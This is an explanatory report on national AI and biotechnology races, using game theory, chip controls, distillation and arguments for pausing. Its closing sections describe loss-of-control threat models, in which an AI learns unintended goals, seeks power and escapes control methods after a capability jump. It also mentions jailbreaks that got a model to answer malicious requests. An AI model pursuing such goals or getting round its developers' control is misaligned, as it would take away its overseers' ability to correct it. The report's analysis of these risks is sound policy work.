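# Competition between nations over biotechnology and AI, and why holding back does not remove the risk

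## What the argument says and what it assumes

A country can stay out of the competition to develop a technology that could do great harm, but staying out does not remove the danger. If another country goes ahead, an accident or attack there can still reach the country that held back, which may also have little influence over how others use the technology. Many people conclude that since someone will build it, it had better be their own country. The United States built an atomic bomb, which it tested in 1945, partly because it feared that Germany would build one. The same reasoning is now common in debates about biotechnology and especially artificial intelligence.

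In this report, abstention means a state's decision not to develop a technology, whatever other states do. Conditional restraint means holding back only if rivals do too, usually with some means of checking on them, called verification. A race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will get a capability first. A lead is the time by which one side is ahead of its nearest rival in a given capability.

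The disputes in biotechnology concern gain-of-function research, heritable genome editing and mirror life. Gain-of-function research gives organisms new or stronger properties, and the contested work makes pathogens deadlier or more transmissible. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. Mirror life refers to hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. The disputes in AI concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly every field. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop.

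Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives one of the plainest recent statements of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that if all companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". A 2023 Time article described the same worry about laboratories, where a careful lab that pauses may leave the future to a reckless one. Neither Amodei nor the article says that speed is harmless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also called building too fast reckless and asked for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without a full halt, so that safety work can keep up.

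### Two risks that abstention leaves in place

Some harms from technology cross borders. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes how pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and how criminal groups stole and used cyberweapons that the US government had developed. It also describes how the physicist Edward Teller realised in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some worry lasted until the first test. A country with no bomb programme would have shared that risk in full. An out-of-control AI system or a deliberate attack would also be a danger to countries that had not developed the technology.

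The other risk is that a country loses its say over a technology because a rival developed it, even if the technology works exactly as the rival intended. Anthropic, in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. How much a country loses by leaving this to a rival depends on how much the futures they want differ. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, wrote that a state that is exploited can ultimately lose its sovereignty, but that it stands to lose less when the two states have compatible ideologies or a common culture. In a modern example from Stafford and colleagues, Russia might well cut corners on safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but Britain would be unlikely to.

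The two risks can move in opposite directions. If the rival's laboratories became the most careful in the world, the danger of an accident spreading from them would shrink, but the loss of say would be as large as before, perhaps larger, because a technology that works gives its owner more influence than one that fails. The conflict grows when there is a safety-performance trade-off, meaning that a developer has to give up speed or capability to lower the chance of disaster. A country worried about accidents will want to make that sacrifice, while one worried about losing its say will want to avoid it. Amodei concedes this for AI, describing a "genuine tension" between taking time to build carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian states.

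A national victory could also leave most of the nation's citizens with no more say than a defeat would. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that even a fully controlled superintelligence would give the few people running it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.

### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument for building has four premises.

1. The rival will build the technology whatever the home country does.
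2. The rival's building endangers the home country.
3. If the home country builds too, that danger falls.
4. The fall is larger than the danger the home country adds by building.

If a rival will build the technology and its building is dangerous, then abstaining is not safe. It does not follow that a nation should build too. A householder whose neighbour stores petrol in the garage is at risk of fire, but filling a second garage with petrol does not help. To justify building, one must also show that it reduces the danger from the rival by more than it adds. Public versions of the argument tend to be mostly about the rival rather than this comparison.

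The claim that the rival will build regardless has wide support. Even a critic such as Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. But "whatever the home country does" is a stronger claim than most advocates need or believe. Amodei sees no way to persuade autocracies to stop, but proposes slowing them by a few years by denying them chips and chip-making equipment. The home country's choices can also speed the rival up. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that an American crash programme to gain decisive superiority could set off the Chinese programme it was meant to answer. If so, the rival's building depends partly on the home country's, and anyone comparing the options cannot treat it as fixed.

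A rival that builds the technology might endanger others through carelessness or through hostility, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay critical of Amodei, objects that autocracy is an internal characteristic of a country and that the relevant question is whether the country is aggressive. That is a fair objection to fears of conquest, but not to fears of accident, since a peaceful government can also lose control of a virus. Bauschard points to a different gap, asking which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last, and how a marginal advantage in one AI model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

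Building might lower the danger by deterring an attack, supplying defences, or giving the home country a say in setting the rules. Amodei adds that a lead gives democracies room to build more carefully. But an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that rivals copy and reverse-engineer AI advances so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American superintelligence project, in which a rival keeps pace if its espionage works and has a motive to attack the project before it is finished if its espionage fails. Superiority may also not be enough to control events. Mateusz notes that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the outcome it wanted.

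Whether the reduction exceeds the added danger depends on who is building and how. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on safeguards, on how carefully developers train a model, and on whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. That seems right, so anyone who claims "we would be safer than they would" needs to show it for a particular developer under particular pressure.

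Katzke and Futerman argue that the premises of the case for racing to superintelligence are not independent of one another. That case usually assumes that the first state to get superintelligence could overwhelm every other military. A system that strong would also be the worst possible one to lose control of. It would probably have to arrive through a very rapid jump in capability, because otherwise rivals could keep up, and a rapid jump leaves little time to develop methods of control. So the more dangerous advocates say a rival's success would be, the harder it is for them to argue that their own state's attempt adds little danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and argue only that the assumption behind the race makes it more likely.

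### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented, only to show how the premises combine. Suppose that if the home country abstains, there is a 60% chance that the rival builds the technology, and that if the rival builds it, there is a 10% chance that it causes a disaster. Abstaining then still leaves the home country with a 6% risk of disaster (60% × 10%).

Now suppose the home country builds in a hurry, with an 8% risk of causing a disaster itself. This spurs on the rival, which now has a 90% chance of building and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it does, adding a 9% risk. If the two disasters are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.92 × 0.91), or about 16.3%. Suppose instead that the home country's programme carries only a 2% risk and somehow also makes the rival's programme much safer, cutting its chance of disaster from 10% to 1% if the rival builds.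 The total is then about 2.9%.

| Home country's choice | Its own risk | Chance the rival builds | Risk if the rival builds | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 0% | 0.6 | 10% | 6% |
| Builds in a hurry | 8% | 0.9 | 10% | 16.3% |
| Builds, and makes the rival safer | 2% | 0.9 | 1% | 2.9% |

The two cases of building start with the same rival, the same fear and the same 6% risk, but they lead to opposite conclusions. In the hurried case, the rival's contribution rises from 6% to 9%, so the argument fails even without counting the home country's own 8%. If the hurried programme had halved the rival's chance of disaster to 5%, building would have lowered the danger from the rival to 4.5%, but the total would still have been about 12%. In the favourable case, the home country could add up to about 5% of its own risk before abstention became safer. That result depends almost entirely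 on the tenfold improvement in the rival's safety. Anyone who relies on that improvement should be able to say where it comes from, perhaps shared safety methods or defences that work against any source of the harm.

Rivals can also agree that neither will build. Another article in Lawfare compares the AI race to a footrace with a large prize for winning and a heavy penalty for losing. If those are the only outcomes, each runner should run as fast as possible, but canceling the race may be better for both if they can agree to it. In the invented example, if an agreement left a 10% chance that the rival would build in secret, and building still carried a 10% risk of disaster, the total risk would fall to 1%.

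The table covers only disasters, not a state's loss of influence. Katzke and Futerman include that loss in an example where the United States is close to superintelligence and believes that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control, with human survival at stake. The United States also expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it refrains, and it considers Chinese military dominance no better than loss of control. A state concerned above all with its own survival would therefore build, since 10% is less than 20%.

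The result depends heavily on treating subjugation as equally bad as extinction. Suppose a Chinese system would also escape control one time in ten. Refraining then means a 2% chance of lost control and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance, and building is better only if dominance is at least 44% as bad as extinction. Some people would put it far lower. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who said of the risk of igniting the atmosphere that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending mankind. The example also assumes that American building removes the Chinese danger completely, which is the strongest form of the claim that building lowers the danger from a rival.

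### The security dilemma

Jervis's security dilemma explains why a rival might speed up in response to a programme that its owner regards as defensive. Many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if no state wants war. Individuals mostly don't face this problem, since they can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbours. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size inevitably threatened any state with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off, including Germany, which had both.

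The dilemma gets worse when governments do not see it. A government that knows its own weapons are for defence may assume that everyone else knows it too, and then take any objection as proof of aggressive intent. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, who at a 1949 Senate hearing compared a country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty to the guilty in the proverb, who flee when no man pursues. Such a state will overestimate how much security it can get by arming, because it considers its own spending but not how other states will react.

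Jervis also reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 that resembles the argument for building. Russia and Britain were both considering railways to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built, and Russia would gain an offensive one if only Russia built. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but it did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

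### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Two countries with two choices each have four possible outcomes. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has standard names for the ways countries can rank these outcomes. In the tables below, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The first number in each cell is for country A.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country's favourite outcome is to build while the other holds back.

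| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or builds (2 rather than 1), and the same is true for B. So both build and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back does little to change this, because each side gains by breaking it even if it fully trusts the other. Restraint requires penalties, or repeated dealings in which cheating now leads to losses later. Jervis notes that when the game repeats indefinitely, each side would give up its ability to cheat if the other lost that ability too.

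The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters keep to their posts, they trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Writers on AI often call it a trust dilemma. In a stag hunt between two countries, each would most like both to hold back.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
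| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country A is sure that country B will hold back, A holds back too, without being forced. If A expects B to build, A builds. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable, so the countries can end up racing even though neither wants anything from the other. The obstacle to restraint is doubt about what the other country will do. Voicing that doubt can make it worse, because a country that learns it is suspected has more reason to expect the other to build. Inspection helps, and so does dividing a large agreement into small steps, so that a betrayal at any one step would do little damage.

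The game is a prisoner's dilemma if a country would build even when certain that its rival was holding back, and a stag hunt if it would then hold back too. Which game applies depends on whether the prize for building alone outweighs the risk of disaster. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the value of building alone as (1 − q)W − qD, where q is the chance that a builder loses control of its AI, W is the value of winning, D is the badness of disaster, and the present state of affairs is worth zero. This value drops below zero, making the game a stag hunt, once q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

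The post is a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, 50% is the right threshold only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. The ratio between the two is open to dispute, and a reader objected in the comments that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may put a very high value on getting it soon.

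*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, gives a similar test for a milder choice, between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. A country that accelerates while the other doesn't is more likely to come first. Its expected gain is the increase in that probability multiplied by the difference between what the first and second country get. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than the shared harm from riskier AI, and mutual restraint can hold if the harm is greater. With invented numbers, if accelerating raises the chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and coming first is worth 10 against 4 for coming second, the gain is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, so a shared harm below 1.2 gives a prisoner's dilemma.

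The LessWrong formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, but that affects how sure a country must be of its rival's restraint before it holds back itself. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the stag hunt with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each if both build, 2 for a lone builder and 0 for the country left behind. Holding back then has the higher expected payoff if a country thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. If the payoff for being left behind is −50 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 86%. Jervis made the same point with a hunter who will starve if he does not eat today, and who may therefore chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his friends. The American dispute over the hydrogen bomb was partly about this. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while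 supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

In both games, a country that expects its rival to build does best to build too, and some people reject both models for that reason. If the worst outcome for everybody is that both countries build, the game is what Jervis calls Chicken, and a country convinced that its rival will build does best not to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that when the harm from losing control is great enough, pausing serves a state's own interest even while its rival races.

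The two countries may also see different risks and rewards, although Abraham and colleagues assume they see the same ones. If one government puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the other at 1%, the first may need only assurance that its rival will hold back before doing the same, while the second would build even with that assurance.

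## The case for staying ahead

Advocates of staying ahead in AI disagree about how much of the American lead to give up for safety. Amodei would give up nearly all of it, while several of the country's most senior politicians would give up little or none.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he named two dangers in a Chinese lead. The first is that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, in which AI does not pursue the goals its developers intended. The second is that, even if those projects avoided the alignment risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

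Amodei's view of slowing down changed in 2026. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 the models were capable enough to learn from, and AI was helping to build its own successors. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to work on alignment. But he says democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects, which could pull ahead if they slowed any further.

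In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

In a post on X on 6 December, Amodei added a condition under which he would accept a pause. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him as opposing any unilateral pause by Anthropic or the American industry, but supporting "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He rated the chances of such a pause as very low, especially of keeping it in place for long, but said "we should try". This softens what he wrote in November. If China verifiably stopped too, there would be no fear of an authoritarian state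 getting there first, and the main drawback would be a delay to the benefits, which Amodei seems willing to accept. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, he believes a global pause could give researchers at least another year or two for safety work.

He thinks a looser global slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would regulate how fast their own companies develop AI. Chip controls, action against copying and better laboratory security would slow China enough that "we can afford the pacing in democracies". China would also slow itself somewhat, because AI threatens the Party politically. Governments might agree on incident hotlines and bans on the most horrific military uses. So in his plan, how careful America can be depends largely on how much it can slow China.

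### The officials' version

Senior US officials argue more simply that the country must keep its lead in AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium on AI development would lose the country its edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the companies should answer for what they create, but that America must stay ahead. Qi (2026) relays both remarks from Reuters reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. President Trump has rejected the industry's calls for a pause, arguing that restrictions would give China an edge, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Some commentators agree, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to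 China*.

Johnson's claim is plausible for a long moratorium but not for a short one. A country with a lead of several months doesn't lose it by waiting one month. A defender of the officials could reply that nobody knows the exact size of the lead, and that a government that might be three or nine months ahead would be unwise to plan on nine. They could add that a delay, once legal, is easy to extend. These are reasons to keep a delay short and give it a clear end date. They are weaker reasons to have no delay at all, unless one also thinks the risk of losing control is small. The officials' quoted remarks do not address that risk.

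### How a lead is meant to buy safety

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, gives the fullest account of how this would work. It describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and is 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028. In the second, the gaps stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

According to Anthropic, a close race pressures companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. With a longer lead, a company that finds a problem can hold a model back and work on the problem before any rival has an equivalent. Defenders also get to use new capabilities first. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.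 Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had developed such a model first, the Chinese state would have had first use of a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself. The company also thinks that China is more likely to negotiate seriously about safety with a country that is well ahead of it.

A simple example shows why Amodei ties restraint at home to controls on China. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind and American ones stop improving their models for a year. The Chinese laboratories catch up after six months and then pull ahead. If controls halve China's speed, catching up takes the full year. If, with those controls in place, American companies halve their own speed instead of stopping, the gap does not close at all.

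Staying ahead reduces the total risk only if the leader is also more careful than the follower. As evidence that American laboratories are more careful, Anthropic points out that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese laboratories also often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. This is good evidence about misuse but weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses to help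 a terrorist might still act against its developers.

A lead over China also does nothing for safety if American companies use it to race one another. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that companies once held models back for many months before release, but that by 2025 outside testing lasted between a few days and a few weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. All this happened while America was ahead. Amodei's plan tries to address the problem by having democratic governments help companies agree on common limits, since some forms of coordination would legally require that help. Johnson prefers self-regulation, which leaves the problem unsolved.

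### Slowing the rival

The main way to slow China is to restrict its access to the chips that train and run AI models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic cites a prediction that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

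Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so anyone who could pay was able to use them this way. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to close this loophole (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

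It is uncertain how much closing these routes would slow China. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge", but that is not an estimate of its size. If Chinese laboratories took twice as long between major releases, and each release brought the same improvement as before, their progress would be half as fast, as in the example above. A smaller slowdown would leave America less room for caution. Much also depends on enforcement, and the Supermicro case suggests there is a lot of money in getting round the rules.

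The other dispute is about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gets some of the stronger model's ability without paying for the research behind it. Developers everywhere do this with their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing so through thousands of fraudulent accounts, calls it industrial espionage, and wants Congress to make clear that it is against the law. By May 2026, the White House science office had published a memo on the practice, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to address it.

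How much distillation matters is less clear. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed close by distilling models and evading restrictions on chips, and it also credits them with world-class talent, but it doesn't say how much each contributes. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who said the laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data. Anthropic is not neutral on this question. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of three researchers the Global Times interviewed about Amodei's September essay, observed that the company competes with Chinese open models.

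Some people think that controls backfire by pushing China to make its own chips and to use them more efficiently. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began, that discovering more efficient methods takes a lot of computing power, and that executives at Chinese laboratories complain about the shortage of chips. Those complaints are fairly good evidence that the controls hurt. But Anthropic's general claim is hard to test, because Anthropic treats a wide gap as a sign that controls work and a narrow one as a sign that they have too many loopholes. A better test would be to tighten the controls and see whether Chinese laboratories then release models less often. If they didn't, either chips were still getting past the controls or computing power matters less than Anthropic believes.

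Trying to stay ahead also strains diplomacy. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that America was pursuing technological hegemony, and one of the researchers in the Global Times objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while seeking to widen the American lead. Anthropic thinks a large lead improves the prospects for talks. It may, if China concludes that it can't catch up and would do better to bargain, but it could equally convince China that any American proposal for a pause is meant to keep it behind.

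### What a lead is worth

Bauschard asks which capabilities a lead would be in, partly because different countries can lead in different ones. One might have the best model on tests of reasoning while another has the most factory robots, the best cyber defences or the most AI in its hospitals and government offices. A lead matters for security when it changes what each side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or recover from, but not if its model only scored slightly higher on a test.

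Anthropic divides the competition into the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and a country's political stability during the economic upheaval. It concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. But it considers intelligence the most important, because a state can deploy a new capability for finding software flaws or steering drone swarms within weeks, and because better AI speeds up research on chips, materials and biotechnology. The first reason is reasonable for cyberattacks, where the weapon is software, but weaker for drones, which still have to be built.

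James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could overturn the military balance between nuclear powers. A state that can destroy several of its enemy's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the invader's drones are. The invader would have to destroy every nuclear weapon in a first strike or block every one launched, and it could never rehearse either operation under real conditions. The defender also has many cheap responses. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its plans by tossing coins, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon concludes that coming first is unlikely to give a military advantage large enough to justify an all-out race.

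If Fearon is right, Amodei's fear that the United States could be dominated militarily is too strong, and so is the hope of dominating China. The argument is less reassuring for democracies without nuclear weapons, which would have to rely on American promises. It also does not answer the worry that China would use AI to strengthen repression at home and export the tools to other autocracies, or set the rules others have to live by. Fearon says he has no considered view on loss of control.

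Governments' beliefs about AI progress may also matter more than the progress itself. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing human-level general AI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic instead expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression. Both could be right at different times. An overwhelming lead may well deter a rival once it exists, but a rival who sees it coming has a reason to act first, and Anthropic's plan requires passing through the period before the lead is established.

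Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, argues for speed for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before advanced AI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals have and assume the worst, and that faster, more open development would shorten it. Her argument depends on governments being able to see one another's progress, so it doesn't support a race in which companies guard their best models and states try to cut off each other's chips. Kreps makes this point herself when she warns against treating AI as a secret weapon for whoever develops it first.

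### Whether the lead leaks

A lead is worth less if the follower can copy it. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader's products show rivals which approaches work. Rivals can also distil the leader's models, use them to speed up their own research, or steal them. Brundage cites a RAND assessment that leading companies were years away from reliably stopping a capable state from stealing their models, and he concludes that, by default, other countries will not be far behind even if America stays ahead.

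Years of heavy American spending have not left China far behind. Anthropic and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* both report estimates that put Chinese models several months behind American ones, or somewhat more. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Qi also cites a JPMorgan analysis that described two open Chinese models from the summer, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, as close to the American frontier and much cheaper to run. A gap in test scores does not translate directly into months, and scores crowd together when tests become easy.

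Critics of pushing the frontier to stay ahead argue that if the follower stays about six months behind no matter what the leader does, going faster means both have dangerous systems sooner, with no extra time for safety.

Defenders of staying ahead reply that the gap is not fixed, because governments and companies can close the channels through which rivals catch up. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based. It also restricted Mythos Preview to chosen partners, and a model that outsiders cannot use is much harder to distil. Anthropic expects an advantage in computing power to compound once AI does more of the research, because whoever has more chips can run more automated researchers.

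But if copying explains much of China's progress, a pause would harm America less than Amodei and the officials fear. Suppose that half of Chinese progress came from copying American models. During an American pause, Chinese laboratories would catch up with the last model they could copy, then advance at half their old speed. America would lose its lead but would not quickly fall far behind. If copying explains little of China's progress, a pause is more dangerous, but cracking down on distillation would do little to slow China. Anthropic and the officials tend to stress both that distillation is important and that slowing down is dangerous, but each claim weakens the other.

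### The case in biotechnology

The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, made a similar case for staying ahead in *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (April 2025). The commission warned that China had treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for 20 years and was rapidly becoming dominant. It was also concerned that American drug companies relied on Chinese contractors such as WuXi AppTec for research and manufacturing. The commission expected biotechnology to have a sudden breakthrough like the arrival of ChatGPT, and said that a country that fell behind might never recover. It gave the United States about three years to act.

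It recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years, creating a national coordination office close to the president, and simplifying the rules for familiar types of products. It also recommended barring companies that work with US national security agencies from using Chinese biotechnology suppliers that pose a security threat. Congress enacted some of these recommendations in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act includes a version of the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal agencies from buying equipment and services from "biotechnology companies of concern" and from contracting with firms that rely on them.

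The commission mainly fears dependence and lost influence, and its case is fairly strong on those grounds. A country that makes its own medicines is harder to coerce. But more American factories would not stop a pathogen escaping from a laboratory elsewhere. The commission's programme also poses less of a dilemma than trying to stay ahead in AI, because the United States could follow all of the recommendations and still decline to make pathogens more transmissible or to edit embryos. In AI, the most capable general model is the main source of both the benefits and the danger, so a country can't as easily pursue the benefits without creating the danger.

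### Building AI to prevent a pandemic

Some people argue for building superintelligence soon, whatever China does, to defend against engineered pathogens. Someone may one day make a pathogen that could kill nearly everyone, and this might happen in any year without strong defences. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could design vaccines within days or detect dangerous work before it was finished, so waiting for safer AI also carries a risk.

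The objection is that AI would increase this danger before reducing it. Nobody can build such a pathogen today because the science isn't advanced enough, and AI speeds up the science. Developers can train models to refuse requests for weapons, but users find ways around refusals, and some competitor's models will probably refuse less reliably. Even a model that always refused would add to the general knowledge of biology that a weapon-maker needs. Compressing a century of progress into a decade also leaves governments less time to notice a new danger and respond. An AI powerful enough to rule out an engineered pandemic altogether would probably need so much control over research that people would no longer be in charge.

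Suppose, for illustration, that the annual risk of an extinction-level pandemic is 0.1%, and that advanced AI would raise it to 0.3% for five years before defences caught up. Waiting ten years to build the AI would then add about one percentage point of pandemic risk. The five dangerous years, with a total risk of about 1.5%, would come either way. Waiting is better if ten years of preparation would cut the combined risk from those five years and from losing control of the AI by more than one percentage point. That reduction would seem easy to achieve to people who think the risk of losing control is 10% or more, but not to those who think it is close to zero.

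The objection is less convincing about the long run. Some defences, such as clean indoor air, good masks and early detection, work against almost any airborne germ, and AI might make them cheap without anyone having to control research. But governments could start on all three now. To justify hurrying towards superintelligence, its advocates would have to name a defence that only superintelligence could provide, and explain why that defence would arrive before the weapons did.

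## The case for holding back even if rivals continue

Many people who want to pause the development of superintelligence want rival countries to pause together. In Astral Codex Ten's invented dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that America and China both slow the training of new models, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. There are also arguments for holding back before a rival agrees to, or even if it never does. Some people argue that building superintelligence is too dangerous for the builder, others that stopping first is the best way to get an agreement, and others that building it is wrong whoever else does it.

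### Winning may be no prize

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, gave an early version of the argument from self-interest in Time in 2023. In an ordinary arms race, one side can hope to get ahead and win. Grace wrote that in a race to build advanced AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case even the leading country can lose by rushing.

Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully. But one person worries that another, Bob, might sprint and would do it less carefully, so this person sprints first, even though that might break the ice. The first sprinter may be right about Bob, but still puts extra strain on the ice and may be the reason Bob starts running.

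Grace argued that whether slowing down is best depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one side's safety work protects everyone, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how others respond. Grace also pointed out that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people but can matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and wealth, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them.

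Katzke and Futerman later made a fuller case from the racers' own assumptions. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a sudden and decisive military advantage, which means it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. They also assume that governments understand this and care above all about survival. A state that tried to win would then have to overcome the risks of war, loss of control over the AI and a concentration of power at home, one after another.

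War is the earliest danger, because a rival would have to act before the project was finished. If China thought an American AI system would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it might judge a limited attack on data centres and chip factories less risky than permanent insecurity. China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first is only partly reassuring, because such an attack could use conventional or cyber weapons. Katzke and Futerman see three ways America might avoid an attack, and a problem with each. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. America might keep its project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. China might hold back because it thought it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety.

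If the project survived, its developers would have to control a system that could act on its own. They might give it the wrong goals, or it might learn goals they didn't intend, and gaining power would help a capable system achieve many kinds of goals. Control methods that worked on earlier systems might fail after a sudden jump in capability, and competition would push developers to move people and money from controlling the system to making it more capable.

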